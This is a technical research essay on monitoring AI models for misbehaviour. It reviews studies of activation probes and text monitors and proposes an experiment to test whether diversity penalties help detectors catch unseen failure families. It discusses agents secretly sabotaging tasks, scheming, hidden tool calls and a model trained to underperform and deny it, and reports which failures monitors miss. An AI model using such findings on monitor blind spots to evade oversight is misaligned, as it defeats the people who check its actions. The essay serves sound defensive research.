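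On Gemini, a linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13 per cent of long attacks, and an ordinary attention probe missed 87.88 per cent. The gap was much wider on jailbreaks, where the linear probe missed 70.48 per cent and the attention probe missed 2.40 per cent. But the attention probe also has a small neural network in front of its heads, so the difference can't be attributed to attention alone. The linear probe may also have been poorly trained. On the public datasets, the same training procedure gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues suspect they had tuned the procedure for larger probes.

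EleutherAI found that one attention head had mixed results against mean pooling on most of its tasks, while eight heads were usually better. The pooling rule matters less when the relevant information is spread throughout a text, because averaging then preserves it.

Mean pooling can be a strong baseline for safety monitoring too. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged a model's hidden states over the tokens of its answer, then trained linear probes on these averages to predict whether a safety classifier, Llama Guard, would label the answer as unsafe. The AUROC was 0.965 on answers to BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, and 0.886 on answers to Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations.

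The probes did worse on prompts from a different source. Those trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.727 on Toxic-chat, and those trained on Toxic-chat had an AUROC of 0.839 on BeaverTails. Both datasets test for unsafe answers in general, so this large drop came from changing the source rather than from holding out a failure family.

Bakker and Louizos also show that AUROC can understate a loss in detection. Their method describes each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, so that a probe can be moved to a different language model without retraining. On BeaverTails, the move lowered the average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864, while the share of unsafe answers caught at a false positive rate of 10 per cent fell from 82.0 to 63.5 per cent.

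## Which other ways of widening coverage have better evidence?

A diversity penalty changes how a detector uses its training data, but it adds no information about what misbehaviour looks like. Developers can add it by collecting more varied failures, labelling failures by type, checking whether an input resembles the training data, or combining monitors that read different things. Researchers have tried all four on language-model monitors, and one benchmark tests monitors on whole families of failures excluded from training.

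### More varied training data

*Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, examines how much training data alone can improve a probe. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and labelled each by whether the model states something it believes to be false. They trained probes on these transcripts with ordinary cross-entropy and no diversity penalty. They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an AI agent works on a legitimate task while secretly pursuing a harmful one.

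Sabotage is not in itself a lie, so the researchers turned it into one. After each of the agent's tool calls they inserted a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They then wrote the agent's answer themselves and compared the probe's scores $f$ for the two possible answers:

$$c=f(\text{transcript, question, "No"})-f(\text{transcript, question, "Yes"})$$

If the agent has begun the harmful task, "No" is a lie and $c$ should be large. On BashArena, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 73 per cent of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A Claude Haiku 5.5 monitor that read the transcript as text flagged 35 per cent. The difference barely showed in their AUROCs, which were 0.980 and 0.976. The researchers set both thresholds on the test data, so the rates are somewhat optimistic, but the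 method was the same for both monitors.

The sabotage tasks lay outside the training data, but they only partly test detection of an unseen failure family, because the inserted question turns sabotage into lying, a familiar failure. The method also depends on what the agent believes. One test model had been fine-tuned to get maths questions wrong in English and to deny doing so. The probe distinguished its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, and the researchers give evidence that the model did not believe, when asked, that it had this goal.

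More training data kept improving the probes. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full training set raised AUROC for all 12 combinations of probe and model. The gain was clear for nine of them, though most gains were 0.01 or less. Using transcripts from more sources helped much less. The researchers tested this by training 640 probes, varying the number of sources while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. More sources gave a clear gain in 16 of 108 comparisons, and 15 of those 16 used only 6,000 transcripts. With 39,000 transcripts, doubling the sources from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

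That is a surprisingly weak result for variety, but all 28 sources contain the same basic failure, and the researchers built 19 of them by adding a follow-up question to an existing dataset. A better test would include different kinds of failure.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a deliberately narrow training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Its seven test sets contain jailbreaks, lies about failed tool calls, hidden tool calls, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy and attempts to control the user. A language model checked samples of the training data for these failures. It usually flagged under 1 per cent of conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. The monitors are language models fine-tuned on the training set,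 so they have read about deception and jailbreaks in pretraining but have not been trained on labelled examples of them.

To measure the value of variety, Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the other six failures when testing on the seventh:

- They trained six monitors, each on the original data plus one of the six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any monitor flagged it.
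- They trained one monitor on the original data plus all six failures together.

Both approaches should catch a new failure that resembles one of the six. The single monitor should do better only if it learns something more general from training on many failures at once. It did much better on hidden tool calls and scheming, but the two were about equal on most of the other failures.

This comparison may understate the benefit of variety. Each of the six monitors' thresholds allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar, safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6 per cent, while the single monitor had to stay at 1 per cent.

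Varied data take a lot of work to collect and label, though a few examples can help a lot. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic conversations and tested them on real ones. Adding 32 labelled examples of the real data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. For a new kind of failure, somebody has to find those examples first. Training on varied data barely changes the computation needed to run the detector, except that the method in *Telling FIBS* makes the agent's model read a short question and answer twice after every tool call.

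### Detectors for named failures

Another way to make detectors differ is to give each one its own label. In an ordinary attention probe, every head receives the same correction, $\sigma(f(S)+b)-\ell$. Suppose a developer instead trains head $h$ to predict a separate label $\ell_h$, such as "destruction" for one head and "secrecy" for the other. If $o_h$ is the head's output and $b_h$ its own constant, its correction becomes

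$$\sigma(o_h+b_h)-\ell_h$$

A text that is destructive but not secretive is labeled 1 for destructiveness and 0 for secrecy, so training pushes the two outputs in opposite directions. The labels make the heads differ and, unlike a diversity penalty, also determine how they differ.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used separate probes for different kinds of deception. They had Gemma 2 9B process the same simple factual statements under an honest and a dishonest instruction, and trained each probe to recognise which instruction the model had received. Because the statements were the same, the probes could not use their wording to tell the instructions apart. A language model wrote a separate pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and dozens more pairs with other phrasings.

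On ten datasets of more realistic deception, a probe with a standard pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Picking the best probe for each dataset separately gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard probe. The largest improvement was on a dataset about lying under pressure, where the probe trained on that kind of lie raised the score from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697.

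The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test labels to choose each probe, and taking the highest of many scores produces some improvement by luck. They report that, on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the standard one when the kind of deception was known beforehand. None of the probes was trained on any of the ten datasets, so each dataset was new in that sense, but all ten involve deception. An operator facing a failure nobody has thought of would not know which probe to pick.

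The operator could run every probe at once, but false alarms would add up. If 16 probes each flagged a different 1 per cent of benign texts, together they would flag 16 per cent. To keep the total to 1 per cent, each probe might need a false positive rate of about 0.06 per cent, and would then catch fewer failures.

In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) divided misbehaviour into 18 "misalignment indicators", elements of a model's thinking that can occur in several kinds of misbehaviour. They trained linear probes to detect these indicators in automatically generated conversations. Across five behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks that differed from the training data. They matched a strong language model acting as a judge and raised few false alarms on ordinary traffic.

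Indicators might help with an unseen failure, since a new kind of misbehaviour may combine familiar parts. In the toy detector, a head trained to recognise secrecy would respond to "send weights secretly" even if every secretive text in training had also been destructive, as long as the head had learned from other texts to tell secrecy from destruction. But Zhou and colleagues tested the indicators on new sources for behaviours they were meant to cover, which is a weaker test than holding out a behaviour entirely.

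Both approaches take little compute to run, since an extra linear probe takes one multiplication per coordinate of a hidden state. Most of the work is in deciding which failures or indicators to name and producing data for each. Language models now do much of this work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instruction pairs for Natarajan and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues generated their training conversations automatically.

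### Flagging unfamiliar input

A detector can also flag a conversation because it looks unlike anything in the training data, even if it doesn't look harmful. Feng and colleagues tested two main measures of unfamiliarity on MOOD, with all seven failures absent from training.

One is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on safe conversations, so that unusual ones would have a higher perplexity. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state $h$ lies from the typical hidden states of safe conversations:

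$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. If safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 units counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. An unusual combination of features can therefore count as a large shift even if no label links it to harm.

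Feng and colleagues added a multiple of the unfamiliarity score to the ordinary monitor's score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce detection of familiar failures, and did not use the held-out failures to choose it. The table gives the share of each type of failure that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught when they flagged 1 per cent of familiar, safe conversations. The last column gives the share of harmless conversations translated into Swahili that the monitors flagged.

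| Monitor | Average of seven failures | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Hidden tool calls | Insecure code | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 38.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five monitors | 37.1% | 48.4% | 28.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One monitor + perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 45.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| One monitor + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 64.7% | 47.7% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
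| One monitor + both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 51.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.8% |
| One monitor + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 52.5% | 47.7% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Adding both measures raised average detection by about seven percentage points. This is the clearest gain on held-out failure families in any of these studies, but much of it came from jailbreaks. Every version still missed more than 90 per cent of hidden tool calls and nearly all insecure code.

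The ensemble result is the most relevant to diversity penalties. The ensemble used the highest score from five fine-tuned monitors, so any one of them could flag a failure, yet it caught slightly fewer failures than a single monitor. Feng and colleagues found that the monitors' outputs were highly correlated, which fits the hypothesis that monitors trained on the same labels learn the same cues. A diversity penalty might have made the monitors differ more, but the experiment did not include one, so we don't know whether that would have helped them catch the missed failures.

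The Swahili column shows that the gain comes with more false positives. If 1 per cent of an operator's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, using both measures would nearly double the overall false positive rate, from 1 to 1.97 per cent. A fair comparison would lower the ordinary monitor's threshold until it had the same false positive rate, and some of the seven-point gain would probably disappear.

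These false alarms can be reduced once somebody notices them. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis distance, the share of Swahili flagged fell from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent, and detection of the seven failures stayed at 44.8 per cent. They also prompted an instruction-tuned model to estimate how certain it was about a conversation (last row of the table). This gained only 2.4 points but flagged hardly any Swahili.

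The Mahalanobis distance takes less compute than perplexity because it reuses the monitor's own hidden states, while perplexity needs a second fine-tuned language model. Either may still take less compute than enlarging the monitor. With Qwen2.5 models, the best combination at 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as an ordinary monitor with 32 billion.

### Reading activations and text

Monitors can also differ in their inputs. A probe reads a model's hidden states, while a text classifier reads only the words. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that the two made uncorrelated errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested the combination on jailbreaks and found that a probe and a small text classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the small text classifier with an even smaller one brought only a modest gain.

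The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, although all of them had trained on data from the same distribution. So changing the monitor's input produced useful differences without a penalty. The comparison does not fully isolate this cause, because the probe may simply have been more accurate than the smallest text classifier.

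Low correlation on its own is weak evidence, as Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, shows with 24 language models that looked for hidden backdoors in computer programs. Jha describes monitor $m$'s score on program $i$ as

$$s_m(i)=k_m\,d(i)+e_m(i)$$

where $d(i)$ is how easy the backdoor is to detect, $k_m$ is how closely the monitor's score follows this, and $e_m(i)$ is the monitor's own error. Two good monitors agree because both find the obvious backdoors. Two bad monitors disagree because each makes its own mistakes. Across 276 pairs, the correlation between two monitors' scores barely predicted how much a pair improved on its better member, with a rank correlation of 0.05.

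Jha then chose panels of three monitors by their skill minus a multiple of their agreement, which acts as a diversity penalty on selection. The table gives the panels' scores on backdoors written by six other models. The score is the area under the ROC curve at false positive rates up to 10 per cent, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.05.

| Choice of monitors | Score |
|---|---|
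| Best single monitor | 0.733 |
| Three, chosen for skill alone | 0.723 |
| Three, agreement weighted 1 | 0.723 |
| Three, agreement weighted 4 | 0.440 |
| Three, chosen for disagreement alone | 0.068 |

A moderate diversity penalty made no difference, and a strong one made the panel much worse. Models from different pretraining families did not work better together either. But all 24 monitors read the same text, so the result does not rule out a benefit from adding activations. The result is also about selecting monitors that were already trained, whereas a penalty on attention heads changes what the heads learn.

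The same caution applies to figures on how many errors a partner corrects. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) used four internal signals to predict whether a model's answers were right. Weaker signals, such as token probabilities, were right on a third to a half of the cases that the hidden states got wrong, but random guessing would do about as well on those cases. The best detector combined three of the signals, which is better evidence that they complement each other. Adding the fourth brought no further improvement.

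Developers usually run the probe first to save computation. McKenzie and colleagues' probes need about a millionth of the computation of comparable language-model monitors, if the hidden states are already available. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the probes caught about 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 per cent for a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers sent the conversations with the least certain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. This combination performed better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

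*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade in which, as in the Gemini one, exchanges with low probe scores never reach the second monitor. A developer who wants to use the second monitor's different evidence has to run it on at least some of those exchanges too, which adds to the cost.

None of these studies of combined monitors held out a whole failure family. McKenzie and colleagues tested on new kinds of data but looked throughout for the same property, whether the stakes were high. Jha changed who wrote the backdoors but not the type of sabotage.

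### The case for a penalty

A diversity penalty takes fewer resources than any of these methods. It needs no new labels, and it is used only during training, so the finished probe takes no more computation than it would without the penalty. The penalty also adds little computation to training. Ten heads form 45 pairs, and comparing their attention weights over 1,000 tokens takes 45,000 multiplications, while projecting a single hidden state from 4,096 coordinates down to 100 takes about 410,000.

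Developers could also use a penalty alongside all four methods. Combining it with varied training data is probably the most promising option. D-BAT and DivDis worked when their unlabelled data separated the relevant cues, and a training set with many kinds of failure may also separate them. For example, if the data include both open destruction and harmless secrecy, a head that the penalty pushes away from detecting destruction has some chance of learning a useful cue, and the task loss can correct it if it raises false alarms.

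A diversity penalty could make detection worse when each head is trained on a named failure. For example, a head for lies about sabotage and a head for lies about a hidden goal may both need the same evidence of lying, in which case pushing them apart would make at least one of them worse. If the monitor also includes an unfamiliarity score or a text classifier, the penalty would affect only the probe's heads, so it could add coverage only for failures that those other parts miss.

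## What experiment would settle the question?

A test of diversity penalties has to measure what the whole detector catches. Even if a penalty leads one head to respond to an unseen failure, ordinary variation in the other heads can hide that response.

### One useful head among ten

Suppose a detector has ten heads. On benign texts, their contributions follow bell curves with the same spread and vary independently. An unseen failure raises one head's contribution by three standard deviations and doesn't affect the other nine. The operator accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of benign texts.

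If the operator knew which head to watch, the threshold would be 2.33 standard deviations above that head's benign average, and the head would catch 75 per cent of these failures. Since the operator doesn't know, one option is to flag a text when any head exceeds its threshold. If each head has a false positive rate of $\phi$, the overall rate is

$$1-(1-\phi)^{10}$$

This stays at 1 per cent only if $\phi$ is about 0.1 per cent. Each head's threshold then rises to 3.09 standard deviations, and the detector catches 47 per cent of the failures.

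An ordinary attention probe adds up its heads instead. The sum of ten independent heads has 3.16 times the standard deviation of one head, so a rise of three standard deviations in one head raises the sum by only 0.95 standard deviations. The detector then catches 8 per cent of such failures. To be caught 75 per cent of the time, a failure would have to raise the useful head by 9.5 standard deviations.

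| How the detector uses its heads | Caught, independent heads | Caught, heads with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Watches only the useful head | 75% | 75% |
| Flags if any head is high | 47% | 49% |
| Adds the heads up | 8% | 3% |
| Flags if any head is higher than the other nine predict | 47% | 83% |

Real heads' scores are often correlated, for instance because every head responds a little to any text about security. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the sum is noisier and catches only 3 per cent. The any-head rule does slightly better than before, because the heads' false alarms partly coincide, so the thresholds can be a little lower.

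Correlation can also be a large advantage. Hall and Jin (2009) showed in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* that a faint signal in a few places is hardest to find when the noise is independent, provided the test uses any correlation there is. The detector in the last row of the table applies this idea. It predicts each head's contribution from the other nine and flags a text if any head is too far above its prediction. With a correlation of 0.5, this removes 45 per cent of each head's benign variance, so the failure stands out by 4.05 standard deviations instead of three. Making the heads less alike would make this detector worse. However, the method needs the heads to be correlated in the same way on unfamiliar benign texts, and they may not be.

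The best rule also depends on how many heads the failure affects. If it raises all ten independent heads by one standard deviation each, the sum catches 80 per cent of such failures and the any-head rule only 17 per cent. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) similarly describes the maximum as suited to signals in a few places and a sum of squares as suited to signals spread over many. Hofmann and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar text did better with the sum over its heads than with the strongest head, so the signal was probably spread out.

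The same arithmetic applies to complete monitors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were indirect. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best single monitor missed 153 requests. When either monitor in a pair could raise an alarm, the best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8 per cent of benign prompts. At that rate, the best single monitor would have missed 116. When Karne held the pair to 1 per cent overall, it missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. An attention probe missed 259 on its own and 276 when paired with a linear probe.

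### Measuring real coverage

A head adds real coverage if the detector catches unseen failures with it that it would miss without it, at the same overall false positive rate. For $n$ failures from a held-out family, let $c_i$ be 1 if the full detector catches failure $i$ and 0 if not. Let $c_i^{-h}$ be the same for the detector without head $h$, after the experimenter resets the threshold. Then

$$\text{gain}_h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\,(1-c_i^{-h}),\qquad \text{loss}_h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-c_i)\,c_i^{-h}$$

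The loss matters because a new head can also push old detections below the threshold. In the example with ten independent heads, removing the useful head from the sum cuts detection from 8.4 per cent to 1 per cent, so that head adds coverage. Removing any one of the other heads raises detection to 9.2 per cent, so each of those heads slightly reduces detection.

Attention overlap and output correlation can't reveal this difference. All ten heads could attend to different tokens, and their outputs are uncorrelated, so by both measures the nine useless heads look as good as the useful one. Correlation can also change while the rate of shared mistakes stays the same. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of probes trained on the same texts with pairs trained on separate halves of the data. Training on separate halves lowered the correlation between logistic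 probes' errors by 0.043, but the probes agreed on wrong answers just as often.

Removing heads one at a time can understate what they contribute. If two heads duplicate each other, removing either one changes little, even if together they catch a whole family of failures. The experiment's main outcome should therefore be the difference in coverage between detectors trained with and without the penalty. The gains and losses from removing individual heads or small groups of heads can then help explain that difference.

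Both detectors need a threshold that really gives the intended false positive rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent benign cases for this:

$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For a rate of 1 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, the minimum is 299 benign cases, with the threshold set at the highest score among them. Setting one threshold on the detector's final score therefore needs far fewer cases than setting ten separate thresholds at 0.1 per cent, which would take about 3,000.

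The experimenter should also count false alarms per task rather than per check, because what matters to the operator is how many harmless tasks are interrupted. If a detector checks an agent ten times during a task, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it interrupts about 40 per cent of harmless tasks, assuming the alarms are independent.

A threshold that is correct on familiar data can give too many false alarms on new data. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent gave 18.7 to 20.0 per cent. Karne's thresholds, which flagged 1 per cent of benign prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations, flagged 2.0 to 3.6 per cent from another. Each held-out failure family therefore needs harmless texts that resemble it, such as confidential work that involves no deception. The experimenter would report coverage at the original threshold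 and again after resetting both detectors to flag 1 per cent of the new benign texts.

### Holding out whole families

The experimenter could collect 12 failure families and run 12 rounds, holding out a different family each time. This is much harder than the usual test. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier of malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) withheld a whole family of datasets, and a detector trained only on compliance violations averaged 0.552 on seven safety benchmarks, barely better than chance.

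Results on familiar data may not show which design is better. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) reports a gap between types of safety probe that largely disappeared when the test benchmark was left out of training.

The experimenter has to fix the list of families beforehand, and similar failures should count as one family. For example, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues has two datasets about deceptive tool use, which would count as one family because training on one improved detection of the other. The 28 sources of false statements in *Telling FIBS* would also count as one family.

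### Choosing the penalty without seeing the answer

The experiment would vary three things:

- The penalty could compare attention weights, the heads' contributions across a batch of texts, or input gradients. Each version would also require every head's contribution to vary by some minimum amount, so that no head can fall silent.
- The penalty's strength could take five values, each ten times the last.
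- The probe could have 4, 10 or 20 heads, with narrower heads in the larger versions to keep the number of parameters the same.

That makes 45 combinations. The experimenter could score each trained probe by both the sum and the any-head rule without training it again.

The method under test has to include a rule for choosing among these combinations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method for unfamiliar data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It compared nine methods on image datasets with several "domains", such as photos and sketches, holding out one domain at a time. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the selection rules it used.

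One of their rules, an oracle, chose settings using labelled data from the test domain. It raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0 to 68.9 per cent, a larger gain than any method achieved over ordinary training when both used the same rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ask researchers to label oracle results clearly and never to compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

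The experimenter could use either of two fair rules to choose the settings. The first is to pick those that do best on new examples of known families, but, as noted earlier, this tends to favour a penalty too weak to matter. The second is to leave out one known family at a time, train on the rest, and pick the settings with the best average coverage of the omitted families. This resembles the real problem more closely, but its results have been mixed. In the image tests, ordinary training averaged 63.8 per cent accuracy under the second rule and 67.0 per cent under the first, though most of the difference came from one artificial dataset.

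Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that took the 16 best of 64 configurations by ordinary validation, then chose the one that did best and most consistently on omitted domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on 14 new domains. Its average gain over ordinary validation alone was 0.097 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule did better on five domains and worse on nine, even though all 14 of its choices had looked more robust on the known domains.

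Leaving out known families still seems the better way to choose a diversity penalty's strength. The experimenter should commit to that rule in advance and publish the coverage at every strength, labeled as hindsight. If even the best strength in hindsight adds no coverage, a better selection rule would not have helped.

### What the penalty has to beat

In each round, most of the detectors would train on six of the 11 known families. The other five would go to a detector trained on more varied data.

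| Comparison | How it differs from the penalised probe | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Same heads and random starting points, $\lambda=0$ | Whether the penalty has any effect |
| Ordinary regularisation | 45 combinations of weight decay, dropout and number of heads, including one | Whether other restraints or equal tuning would do as well |
| Separate probes | Single-head probes trained separately, same total size | Whether random differences are enough |
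| More varied data | All 11 known families, same number of examples | Whether new data would help more |
| Varied data with penalty | As above, with the penalty added | Whether the two work better together |

The separate probes are an important baseline because random ensembles were hard to beat in earlier experiments. The experimenter should combine the probes by the same rules as the heads.

The experiment could also include a method that trains heads to divide the work without a diversity penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses up to 16 probes at one layer and flags a token if any of them fires. During training, every probe must leave benign tokens unflagged, but only one assigned probe has to catch each harmful token. This trains the any-head rule directly and lets the probes specialise as far as that helps them fit the data.

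For the varied-data detectors, each family would supply an equal share of the examples, as *Telling FIBS* did when it measured the effect of training on more data. Its dataset also balances honest and deceptive examples exactly and controls for length, so a probe can't use either as a shortcut.

If some families have only a few real examples, a language model could write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried this with spam detection, starting from one to ten real examples. Doubling the set with generated examples raised the share of spam caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate by about ten percentage points, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Expanding the set 10 or 20 times this way made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the generator's style.

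The computation is manageable. Choosing the penalty by leaving out each of six known families in turn, with 45 settings and five random starting points, requires training 12 × 6 × 45 × 5 = 16,200 probes, but the language model has to process each text only once. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, many of them far larger than a probe.

### Twelve families, not 6,000 transcripts

With 500 failures in each family, the experiment would test each detector on 6,000 unseen failures, but these are far from 6,000 independent results. If a detector misses one case of hidden tool use, it will probably miss most of the others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

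$$1+\rho(\bar n-1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of cases in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 500 cases per family and a correlation of only 0.2, the design effect is about 101, so 6,000 failures give about as much information as 60 independent ones. With perfect correlation, they give only as much as 12.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for this correlation but work poorly with a dozen groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups and says that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5 per cent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that the standard intervals fail in this situation, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better.

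A sign test avoids the problem by counting only the families in which the penalised detector caught more failures. If the penalty had no effect, a gain and a loss would be equally likely in each family. The chance of at least nine gains in 12 would then be 299/4,096, or about 0.07, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. For at least ten gains, it would be about 0.02. Even that slightly overstates the evidence, because the 12 rounds share training families and so aren't fully independent.

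A sign test ignores the size of each change. A penalty that raised coverage by two points in nine families and lowered it by ten in the other three would reduce average coverage by one point. The experimenter therefore also has to report the average change, and can assess it with the exact sign-flip test that Zaveri used. This test computes the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the changes (4,096 for 12 families) and checks how unusual the observed average is.

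If both detectors catch nothing in a family, that family is a tie and drops out of the sign test. Ties could easily occur, since the ordinary monitor in Feng and colleagues' main results caught 0.0 per cent of insecure code. With three ties, the penalty would need to improve detection in eight of the remaining nine families.

The experiment needs multiple random starting points, although adding more doesn't make up for too few families. In 11 of Zaveri's 14 test domains, the new rule's choice beat the ordinary rule's choice with some starting points and lost with others. In the Gemini study, picking the best of 100 trained copies changed the error about as much as switching between the two searched designs. The experimenter might train 20 copies of each final detector, average their coverage within each family, and count that average as one result.

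The choice of failure family also matters more than the design of the probe. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested five probe designs on 29 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time, and the results varied mainly with which one they left out. Comparing detectors within each family removes some of this variation, but 12 families may still be too few. If a penalty truly helped with three quarters of all failure families, an experiment with 12 would reach the ten gains required by the sign test only 39 per cent of the time. An experiment with 30 families would need 20 gains and would reach them 89 per cent of the time. Finding 30 distinct failure families would probably be harder than training the probes.

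The experimenter also needs a single main comparison. If they tested each of the nine combinations of penalty type and head count separately, the chance that at least one would reach ten gains by luck could be as high as 16 per cent if the tests were independent. If the selection rule chooses the combination in each round, there is only one test.

### How to read the results

The clearest sign of real coverage would be the penalised detector catching more failures than the unpenalised one in at least 10 of the 12 families, with an average gain above a margin fixed in advance, such as two percentage points. It should also beat the separate probes and a detector trained with ordinary regularisation. If ordinary regularisation does equally well, the penalty may be useful, but there is no reason to credit diversity for the gain.

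The experimenter could then check the explanation by replacing cues in the newly caught texts, as in the earlier test of what evidence a head uses. If a head that responds to secrecy was responsible for catching a text, the detector should miss that text once the secretive wording is replaced.

Diversity would be cosmetic if attention overlap fell sharply but coverage stayed the same. To show this, the whole confidence interval for the average change in coverage should lie within the margin of −2 to +2 points. A nonsignificant result isn't enough, because with 12 families the experiment could miss a useful gain. If the interval is wider than the margin, the experiment is inconclusive.

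A head might also catch many unseen failures at its own 1 per cent threshold while the detector misses them. The head would then be using new evidence, and the detector would be missing the failures because of how it combines its heads. To find such a head, the experimenter has to look at the held-out family's labels, so this result could suggest a better combination rule but wouldn't count as coverage. The new rule would need a test on fresh families.

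The penalty would be harmful if coverage fell in most of the held-out families, or if the detector caught fewer failures from the families it trained on. It could also raise false alarms while appearing to improve coverage. Suppose the penalised detector catches five percentage points more failures at the original threshold, but flags 3 per cent of unfamiliar harmless texts instead of 1 per cent. The experimenter should then reset the threshold so that it flags 1 per cent of those texts again. If the gain disappears, the penalty added no coverage.
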